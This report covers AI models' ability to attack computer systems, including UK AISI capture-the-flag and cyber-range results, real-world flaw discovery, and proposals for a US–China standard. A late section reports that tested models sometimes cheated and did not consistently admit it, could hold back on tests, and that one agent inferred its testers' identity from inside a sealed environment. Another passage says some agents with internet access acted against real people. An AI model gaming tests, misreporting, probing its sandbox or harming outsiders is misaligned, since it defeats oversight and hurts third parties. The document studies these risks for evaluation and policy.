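# AI models' ability to attack computer systems, and proposals for a US–China cybersecurity standard for AI

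## Software flaws, AI models and what a shared standard could mean

Computer security means keeping computers under their owners' control when others want to control them. Many attacks rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. For decades, finding such flaws required scarce, well-paid specialists. In 2026, general AI models began to do a good deal of this work, and the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, began discussing the danger. American officials have suggested several kinds of cooperation, and analysts in both countries have proposed common rules. The potential effect of those rules depends on how people find and repair flaws, and on who controls an AI model once it exists.

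### From a mistake in the code to an attack

Suppose a company sells a program that hospitals, law firms and town councils use to receive documents over the internet. About 10,000 organisations run a copy. For six years the program has contained a mistake that nobody knows about. In unusual conditions, the mistake lets a stranger read files meant only for the owner.

Someone who finds a flaw before the software's maker knows about it holds a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet. To attack a system, they also need an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability. Some flaws turn out to be unreachable in practice, or can at most crash the program. Because building an exploit is a separate skill from finding a flaw, an AI model may be good at finding flaws and mediocre at exploiting them.

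The finder can sell the flaw to criminals or to a broker who supplies a government agency, which can then use it to spy secretly until someone else finds the same flaw. The finder can instead choose coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing only after a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The deadline is commonly ninety days, and it exists because some makers would otherwise put off fixing the flaw. In the invented case, the maker takes sixty days, then issues a patch (a corrected piece of the program) and a notice of what it repairs.

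The notice has to be public so that customers know to install the patch. Attackers read it too, and anyone who compares the new version with the old one can learn where the mistake was. The flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it may well be more dangerous than before, because it is now publicly known and nearly every copy of the program still contains it. Installation is slow. One of the law firms has forgotten that it owns the program, the hospital cannot take the system offline on a weekday, and the council's contractor tests every update first.

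A made-up example shows why this gap favours attackers. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining open copies every thirty days. Attackers who need twenty days after the notice to build an exploit find about 6,300 of the 10,000 copies open, while those who need one day find about 9,800. Faster patching helps, but much less against attackers who need only one day. If owners patch half of the remaining copies every five days, attackers who need twenty days find only about 600 open, while those who need one day still find about 8,700.

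Defenders' diligence therefore helps mainly when attackers are slow, and an AI model that speeds up exploit writing doesn't speed up the hospital's maintenance. An attacker can also write an exploit once and try it everywhere, while every owner has to install the patch separately. Models can help defenders too, by finding flaws before a product ships and by drafting patches. Which effect is larger depends a lot on who gets capable models first and how quickly makers' fixes get installed.

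### How a model acts, and who can stop it

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next request. This loop can run hundreds of times without a person stepping in. On a security task, the agent might read part of a program's source code, write a test for a suspected flaw, run the test, read the error message and revise its guess.

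Software makers use the same loop to repair their software, with much the same requests, which is the main reason rules about misuse are hard to write. Agents mainly add scale. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, Kyle Chan argues that hundreds or thousands of agents could search for security gaps in parallel, and that individuals or small groups may now have abilities once limited to states and their armed forces. Chan describes this risk but does not measure it.

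Who can stop such an agent depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Many of the most capable American models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on computers it controls and offers the model as a service. Every request goes through the company, so it can apply safeguards, which are measures that block or limit harmful uses. It can refuse certain requests, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic temporarily withdrew its public model, Claude Fable 5, in response to a US government order restricting foreign access to the company's newest models (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

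An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Many writers, including most of those cited here, call such models "open source". The developer cannot see what users do with the model and cannot recall it. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a user can undo this with further training. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a July 2024 US government report on this difficulty and call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem. They also note that almost all of China's models are open, in a deliberate effort to embed them in technology at home and abroad, and that the United States does not restrict its own open models. The Trump administration encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

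Open-weight models can help defenders because a hospital or a small software maker can run one on its own machines, without sending private code to anyone or needing a foreign company's permission.

### Theft, misuse and warning

People who ask for "a cybersecurity standard for AI" may want any of three things, and the three call on different parties to act.

A shared standard could mean protecting the AI system itself, above all its weights, against theft. Developers would have to limit which employees can reach the weights, watch for large transfers out of their data centres and secure the machines on which the model runs. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it beyond the reach of the company's safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this meaning in May 2026, when he spoke of practices to "make sure nonstate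 actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander. It is not obvious how that aim could apply to open-weight models, which nonstate actors can already download. If either government suspects the other of wanting its companies' weights, it also has little reason to explain in detail how those companies guard them.

A different kind of standard would limit what a model helps its users to attack. The developer would test the model before release to find out how much it could help an attacker, and add safeguards to match. Chan's essay in the Brookings collection proposes common guidelines of this sort for cyber, chemical and biological uses. The argument for making them common is what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker whose request is refused by one country's models switches to the other's. This is a good argument for closed models but a weaker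 one for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. For open-weight models, the useful part of a standard may be the testing, since a developer can still withhold the weights of a model that proves too helpful to attackers. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, broadly supports Chan, on the condition that the limits target clearly defined high-risk uses and do not hold back the spread of AI in general.

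The remaining meaning is incident notification, a duty or practice by which one government tells the other about a serious AI-related event. It concerns governments more than developers. The event might be an agent escaping its operator's control, or a criminal group using a model against banks in both countries. Chan's example is an attacker who disguises an attack on one country so that it appears to come from the other. A direct line would let the two governments compare what they know before either retaliates. This is the least demanding option, since no company has to change a model and no government has to open a laboratory to inspectors. But it helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if both sides roughly agree on what counts as serious.

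Proposals often mix these meanings. Chan also wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. This would help developers improve their safeguards, and it would require a channel between the governments, or at least between companies.

Analysts also disagree about how binding any of this should be, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe the range of views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both positions are too ambitious. They propose that technical experts from each side describe how they test models and reduce risks,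 without making either side's conduct conditional on the other's. They reject a binding treaty and "even shared norms" as aims, so on their view a shared standard would also be too ambitious for the near term.

### Why these two governments, and how far they have come

Many countries have an interest in secure software, but the main argument for starting with the United States and China is that AI development is concentrated there. Chan writes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and run the "vast majority" of the world's top models, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. A rule that both accepted would therefore cover most frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time), while a rule that only one accepted would leave attackers free to use the other country's models.

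Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* adds that Washington had suggested asking both countries' laboratories to "police themselves" and share information. The visit produced a narrower agreement to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements side by side. Their wording is nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

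That channel is the closest thing to a shared rule so far, but public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in mid-November in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said only that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

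No agreed text of a cybersecurity standard for AI was public by late November 2026. The Chinese account of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks but does not mention a standard. Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns human involvement in military decisions. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which suggests that at least some in Washington see the threat of such attacks as a reason to compete harder.

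### April to December 2026 in brief

- 7 April: Anthropic announces that its model Claude Mythos Preview has found previously unknown vulnerabilities. It withholds the model from the public and starts Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use it to secure their systems.
- May: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirms that they agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
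- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology.
- 12 June: The US government restricts foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdraws Fable 5. By mid-July the government has lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users, MacCarthy and Schonander report.
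- September: Economic officials from both countries meet in New York and discuss early warnings of AI threats. Xi's state visit to Washington follows on 23–25 September and yields the dialogue and the incident channel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.
- 16 November: Three days before the leaders meet again, the US Commerce Department tightens China's access to advanced AI chips.
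- 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Bessent says the next day that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.
- Mid-December: The two leaders are due to meet for the fourth time in the year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

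## Controlled tests of attack ability

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own measurements of the model. AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Much of the public evidence on what such models can do to a computer network comes from its tests. Testers build a system for a model to attack, so they can repeat the attack, vary the model and compare scores, none of which is possible with a real incident. However, the scores depend heavily on how closely the test system resembles a real network.

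### Puzzles and imitation networks

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task, a contained security puzzle. Testers set up a deliberately flawed system, hide a short string of characters (the flag) in it and give the model a set of tools. The model passes if it returns the right string. A program can check this instantly, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was good. Speed matters because testers often have only a short time with a new model before its release. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute explained that this is why it largely skipped the graded question-and-answer tests common in 2023 and commissioned its own puzzles.

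AISI sorts the puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70, taken from a suite of 96. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, 25 are at apprentice level (one to three years in the field), 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years) and eight at expert level. A model usually gets five attempts at each puzzle, and its score is the average success rate. A model that solved six of the eight expert puzzles every time, a seventh on two attempts out of five and the last one never would have an expert score of 6.4 out of 8, or 80%.

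Each attempt also has a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes. For its puzzles, AISI has used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare models over several years, and 50 million for harder tasks and recent models.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company combines many, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to part of the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates a site with industrial control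 equipment and has seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. On both ranges, testers count how many runs reach the end and the average number of steps completed, so partial progress gets some credit.

### The spring 2026 results

Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

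If three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps and the average across all ten was 22, the other seven averaged about 18. Its unfinished runs therefore got only slightly further, on average, than a typical Opus 4.6 run. Much of the improvement came from the minority of runs that got past the difficult middle of the attack.

The model failed to complete the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that it is weak at attacking industrial equipment.

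AISI took a finish on The Last Ones to show only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The range had no security staff, lacked much of the defensive software that companies use and imposed no penalty when the model did something that would set off an alarm. The lack of a penalty could matter a lot over 32 steps. An attacker who never failed at a step but had a 5% chance at each one of triggering an alert that ended the attack would finish only about 19% of the time, compared with 100% on a range with no alerts.

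Within weeks, AISI tested a later saved version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

### What ten runs can establish

Going from 3 finishes to 6 looks like a doubling, but a model's runs vary, and ten is a small number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much doubt remains. It gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with the observed result. For a success share p in n runs, the 95% interval is

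(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 finishes in 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap widely, so a true rate of, say, 45% could easily have produced either result.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly is stricter than checking whether their intervals overlap, which is only a rough guide. If the checkpoints were equally able and nine of their twenty runs finished, chance alone would split the nine finishes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The runs on The Last Ones therefore don't establish an improvement by themselves. A real improvement is more likely given that the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower three times, while the older one never did.

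Even one complete success in ten runs shows that a model can carry out the whole attack under those conditions. That may matter more to a defender than the success rate, since an attacker can often try again.

More runs would make comparisons easier. If the same success rates held over fifty runs each, the intervals would be about 19% to 44% and 46% to 72%, which do not overlap. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so fifty runs would cost about $4,250. At around that price, testers are more likely to be short of time with an unreleased model than short of money. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that repeats a test until the result is precise enough.

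### Time horizons

Finish rates on one range are a weak measure of the pace of progress, so AISI also estimates time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds at a set rate, usually 80%. To find how long the tasks take humans, AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on the tasks and uses the results to work out the task length at which success falls to the chosen rate.

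Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks that take an expert five minutes, 80% of those that take half an hour and 40% of those that take four hours. Its 80% horizon is half an hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, which could be two minutes or a whole day. AISI gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

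In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the slower rate and about 5.9 at the faster one. A horizon of 16 minutes would therefore grow in a year to 45 minutes at the slower rate, or to just over an hour and a half at the faster one. After two years, it would be about two hours at the slower rate and nine hours at the faster one.

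An estimate that nearly halves in three months is a poor basis for long forecasts. AISI checked how much the later figure depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a yearly growth factor between about 5.3 and 7.6. Results from METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Software engineering is a broader skill than attacking systems, but the agreement makes it less likely that the rapid trend is a quirk of AISI's puzzles.

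Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends, and AISI's tasks were too easy to measure how far. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and the sixth once AISI removed it. To locate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. Without them, testers know only that the horizon is long. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

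### How the budget changes the score

AISI set the 2.5-million-token limit because recent models would otherwise solve so many puzzles that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Because of the limit, the published horizons underestimate what a model can do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

The size of the underestimate depends on the model. AISI has explained that a larger token budget made little difference until recently, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models do benefit from a larger budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Performance rose log-linearly with computing budget, so going from 10 million to 100 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million,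 and the researchers saw no plateau.

A tight token limit can make a capable model fail a long attack. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's later work on token budgets, said that no tested model solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 20 million would never have seen Mythos Preview finish and might have concluded that it could not do the attack. The Decoder also noted that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones did, so a tight limit underestimates ability more with each generation.

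A low score under a fixed budget is weak evidence that a model is safe, though a high score is fairly strong evidence of ability. An agreement that set a capability threshold would have to state the budget along with the score. Otherwise, the two sides could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it meets the threshold.

### Harder ranges and the autumn models

After the spring results, AISI set out to build networks with better defences. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike earlier ranges,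 has no weak path planted for the model to find.

Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tried them on it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 12, with the other stopped by an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

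The small sample is a much less serious problem here. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is about 76% to 100%, so a low true success rate on this range is very implausible. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy is still simpler than a well-run company's network. It was smaller than a typical corporate network, had no internet connection and had no security team on duty, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A configuration error also gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block. AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for measuring ability but means that an ordinary OpenAI customer would not get the same results.

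A week later AISI published results from three other new ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well on these ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026. The defences on AISI's ranges now include real-time antivirus software and patched machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 runs of 10 on the range called "Doing Life" and Mythos 5 finished 2, and that neither model completed Zero Energy. These are too few runs to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, or to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction.

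The following table puts the range results side by side, with intervals calculated from the run counts.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
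| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its own safety framework, and AISI said the Zero Energy results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results are relevant mainly to the second criterion.

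Results from another outside tester, the security company Irregular, give a reason for some caution. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the company's benchmark of real products and networks with their normal defences in place, where nobody has planted a flaw or told the model where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, and that its offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Whether that conflicts with AISI's result depends on what "hardened" means. Zero Energy is much better defended than The Last Ones, but presumably less well defended than the toughest systems Irregular tried.

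Irregular's smaller tests measure single skills, which AISI's finish rates do not. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. It barely improved on avoiding detection, the skill that matters most when someone is watching the network, scoring 52% compared with 51%. The Zero Energy network had no security team, so the finishes there probably overstate how well the same models would do against an alert team.

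### Benchmarks built on real flaws

A range is an invented network, even when the software on it is real. Other tests use flaws that people have already found in widely used programs. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes ExploitBench as giving a model a known vulnerability and asking it to develop a complete working exploit. The benchmark therefore tests a model's ability to exploit flaws but not to find them. According to the security vendor MindFort, it contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and a model passes if it can make a real copy of the browser run code of the attacker's choosing.

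GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39.0% when OpenAI tested it on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch by the Italian technology firm noze, interprets the perfect score as a sign that the test is exhausted. That seems right, but the model may also have seen material about the older flaws in training, since more has been written about them, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The lower score is more relevant to defenders, because attackers want to exploit recent flaws before owners install the patches. It is still high enough to worry about, since it means exploiting about two in five recent browser flaws.

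Tests with planted flaws can mislead in a similar way. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine frontier models, and all of them, whether American or Chinese, open or closed, scored near the maximum against a planted flaw. Against a genuine flaw in a large software library that the models had not seen before, all nine scored zero, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports. One of them failed even though it had correctly analysed the vulnerable part of the library. The result shows that a near-perfect score on planted flaws may reveal little about a model's ability to find unknown ones, though a test on one genuine flaw can't show that models are bad at this in general.

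### Open-weight models and Chinese tests

For a US–China standard, the gap between the two countries' models and who can run them matter as much as the models' absolute ability. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

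In its July study of open-weight models, AISI estimated how many months they lag behind closed models by matching each one to a closed model with similar scores and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and its overall result only matched that of Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence than the puzzle results because it has few ranges and many puzzles.

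The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, against about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for this work. But for the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

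AISI's December results suggest that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed roughly the same as both have become better at attacks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. The model refused none of the tasks in AISI's tests. A developer or government that holds back a closed model may therefore delay attackers by about half a year, during which defenders can patch their systems. That delay is useful, but a standard that covered only closed models would offer little else.

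Chinese institutions also run tests, and the best-documented come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its July 2025 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets two levels for each danger, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model tested crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Researchers at the laboratory then published PACEbench, a benchmark based on real, publicly known vulnerabilities. The simplest tasks involve a single vulnerable machine. In harder ones, the model faces a network and must find the vulnerable machines, combine several vulnerabilities or get past defensive software. Seven frontier models struggled with the complex tasks, and none got past the defences.

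Both studies predate Mythos Preview, so their reassuring results are out of date, but their methods are less dated. PACEbench included working defences months before AISI reported results on defended ranges, and the yellow and red lines resemble the capability levels that American developers use. American and Chinese testers already ask similar questions about the same kinds of ability, which is somewhat encouraging for the exchange of testing methods that officials have discussed. Nobody has yet published a case of the two governments running the same test on the same model.

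### Shortcuts and models that recognise a test

Test design distorts scores through budgets and planted flaws, and a model's own behaviour can distort them too. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, which it defines as acting outside the scope of the task. A model that reaches the flag through a gap in the test software has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. The Decoder reported that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. It also noted that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked. Testers therefore have to read the records of successful runs before counting them.

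Cheating makes scores too high, but a model could also make its score too low by recognising a test and holding back. This would be harder to catch, because a deliberate failure looks much like an ordinary one. Such recognition is clearly possible. In April 2026 AISI put an agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed-off test environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. None of the attack scores above comes with evidence that a model held back, and results like 12 out of 12 leave little room for it. The concern applies to low scores, and it would be greater if a government or company could benefit from its model failing.

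Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in some of its tests because real attackers have it. During one exercise with seven models and 122 runs, some agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring by staff or software (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Those limits make the tests safer but somewhat less like real attacks.

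## Flaws found in real software

Tests with planted flaws and imitation networks don't show whether a model can find mistakes in software that people actually use. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was largely about such software. According to a summary on the website Mostly Serious, the company said that researchers had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. There is no complete list of the flaws in real software, so someone has to check each supposed flaw. Outsiders usually can't examine a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it.

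### What Project Glasswing reported

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar one. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*, the launch partners included the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and large technology companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. After one month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and the partners together had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

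The model also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The website Anti-Abuse reports that the model flagged 6,202 possible high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had confirmed that about 1,094 of these were real and of high or critical severity. The findings included a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. All these counts date from spring 2026 and come from Anthropic and its partners, of which Anti-Abuse says there are roughly 50.

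Makers fixed flaws much more slowly than the model found them. Mostly Serious notes that they had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published its technical account in April. In its May update, Anthropic said that the pace was picking up. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, Microsoft expected its batches of patches to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These figures don't include the share of the model's findings that makers had fixed or the number of customers who had installed the fixes. When it later expanded the project, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

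### Why a raw count says little

Suppose a company runs a model over a large program and gets 1,000 reports. Reviewers find that 400 describe no mistake and another 300 duplicate other reports. That leaves 300 distinct flaws. Perhaps 60 of them would let an attacker do serious harm, and an attacker could reach 15 of those from outside. The company could truthfully announce 1,000 reports, 300 flaws or 15 urgent ones.

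The number of reports people have reviewed matters as much as the number they have confirmed. If reviewers had checked all 6,202 open-source candidates and confirmed 1,094 as serious, the share confirmed would be only about 18%. If they had checked only 2,000, the share would be about 55%, and thousands of real flaws might remain among the unreviewed candidates.

False alarms also take up skilled reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs four hours for each report, confirming each real flaw takes an average of 20 hours when one report in five is real, and five hours when four in five are. A model that found no more flaws but raised fewer false alarms would therefore be a large practical improvement, particularly for volunteer projects.

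Severity ratings need checking too, because whoever finds a flaw has a reason to rate it highly. Ratings can also be too low, because bugs that look harmless individually may be dangerous together. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into one serious attack.

Outsiders can best check a reported flaw after the software's maker has repaired it and published a notice, and the flaw has an entry in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. Before that, the finder can publish a digital fingerprint of its report and release the report itself later. The fingerprint proves that the report existed on a certain date, but not that a model did the work without expert help. Otherwise, outsiders depend on the finder, the maker or a reviewer hired by one of them.

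### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compiled the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and reaches a different conclusion about each.

On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index so that it could compare models that had not all taken the same tests. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend in index scores since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, developers would have reached the same level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

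Much of the jump came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic built SCONE-Bench from 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every contract it was given.

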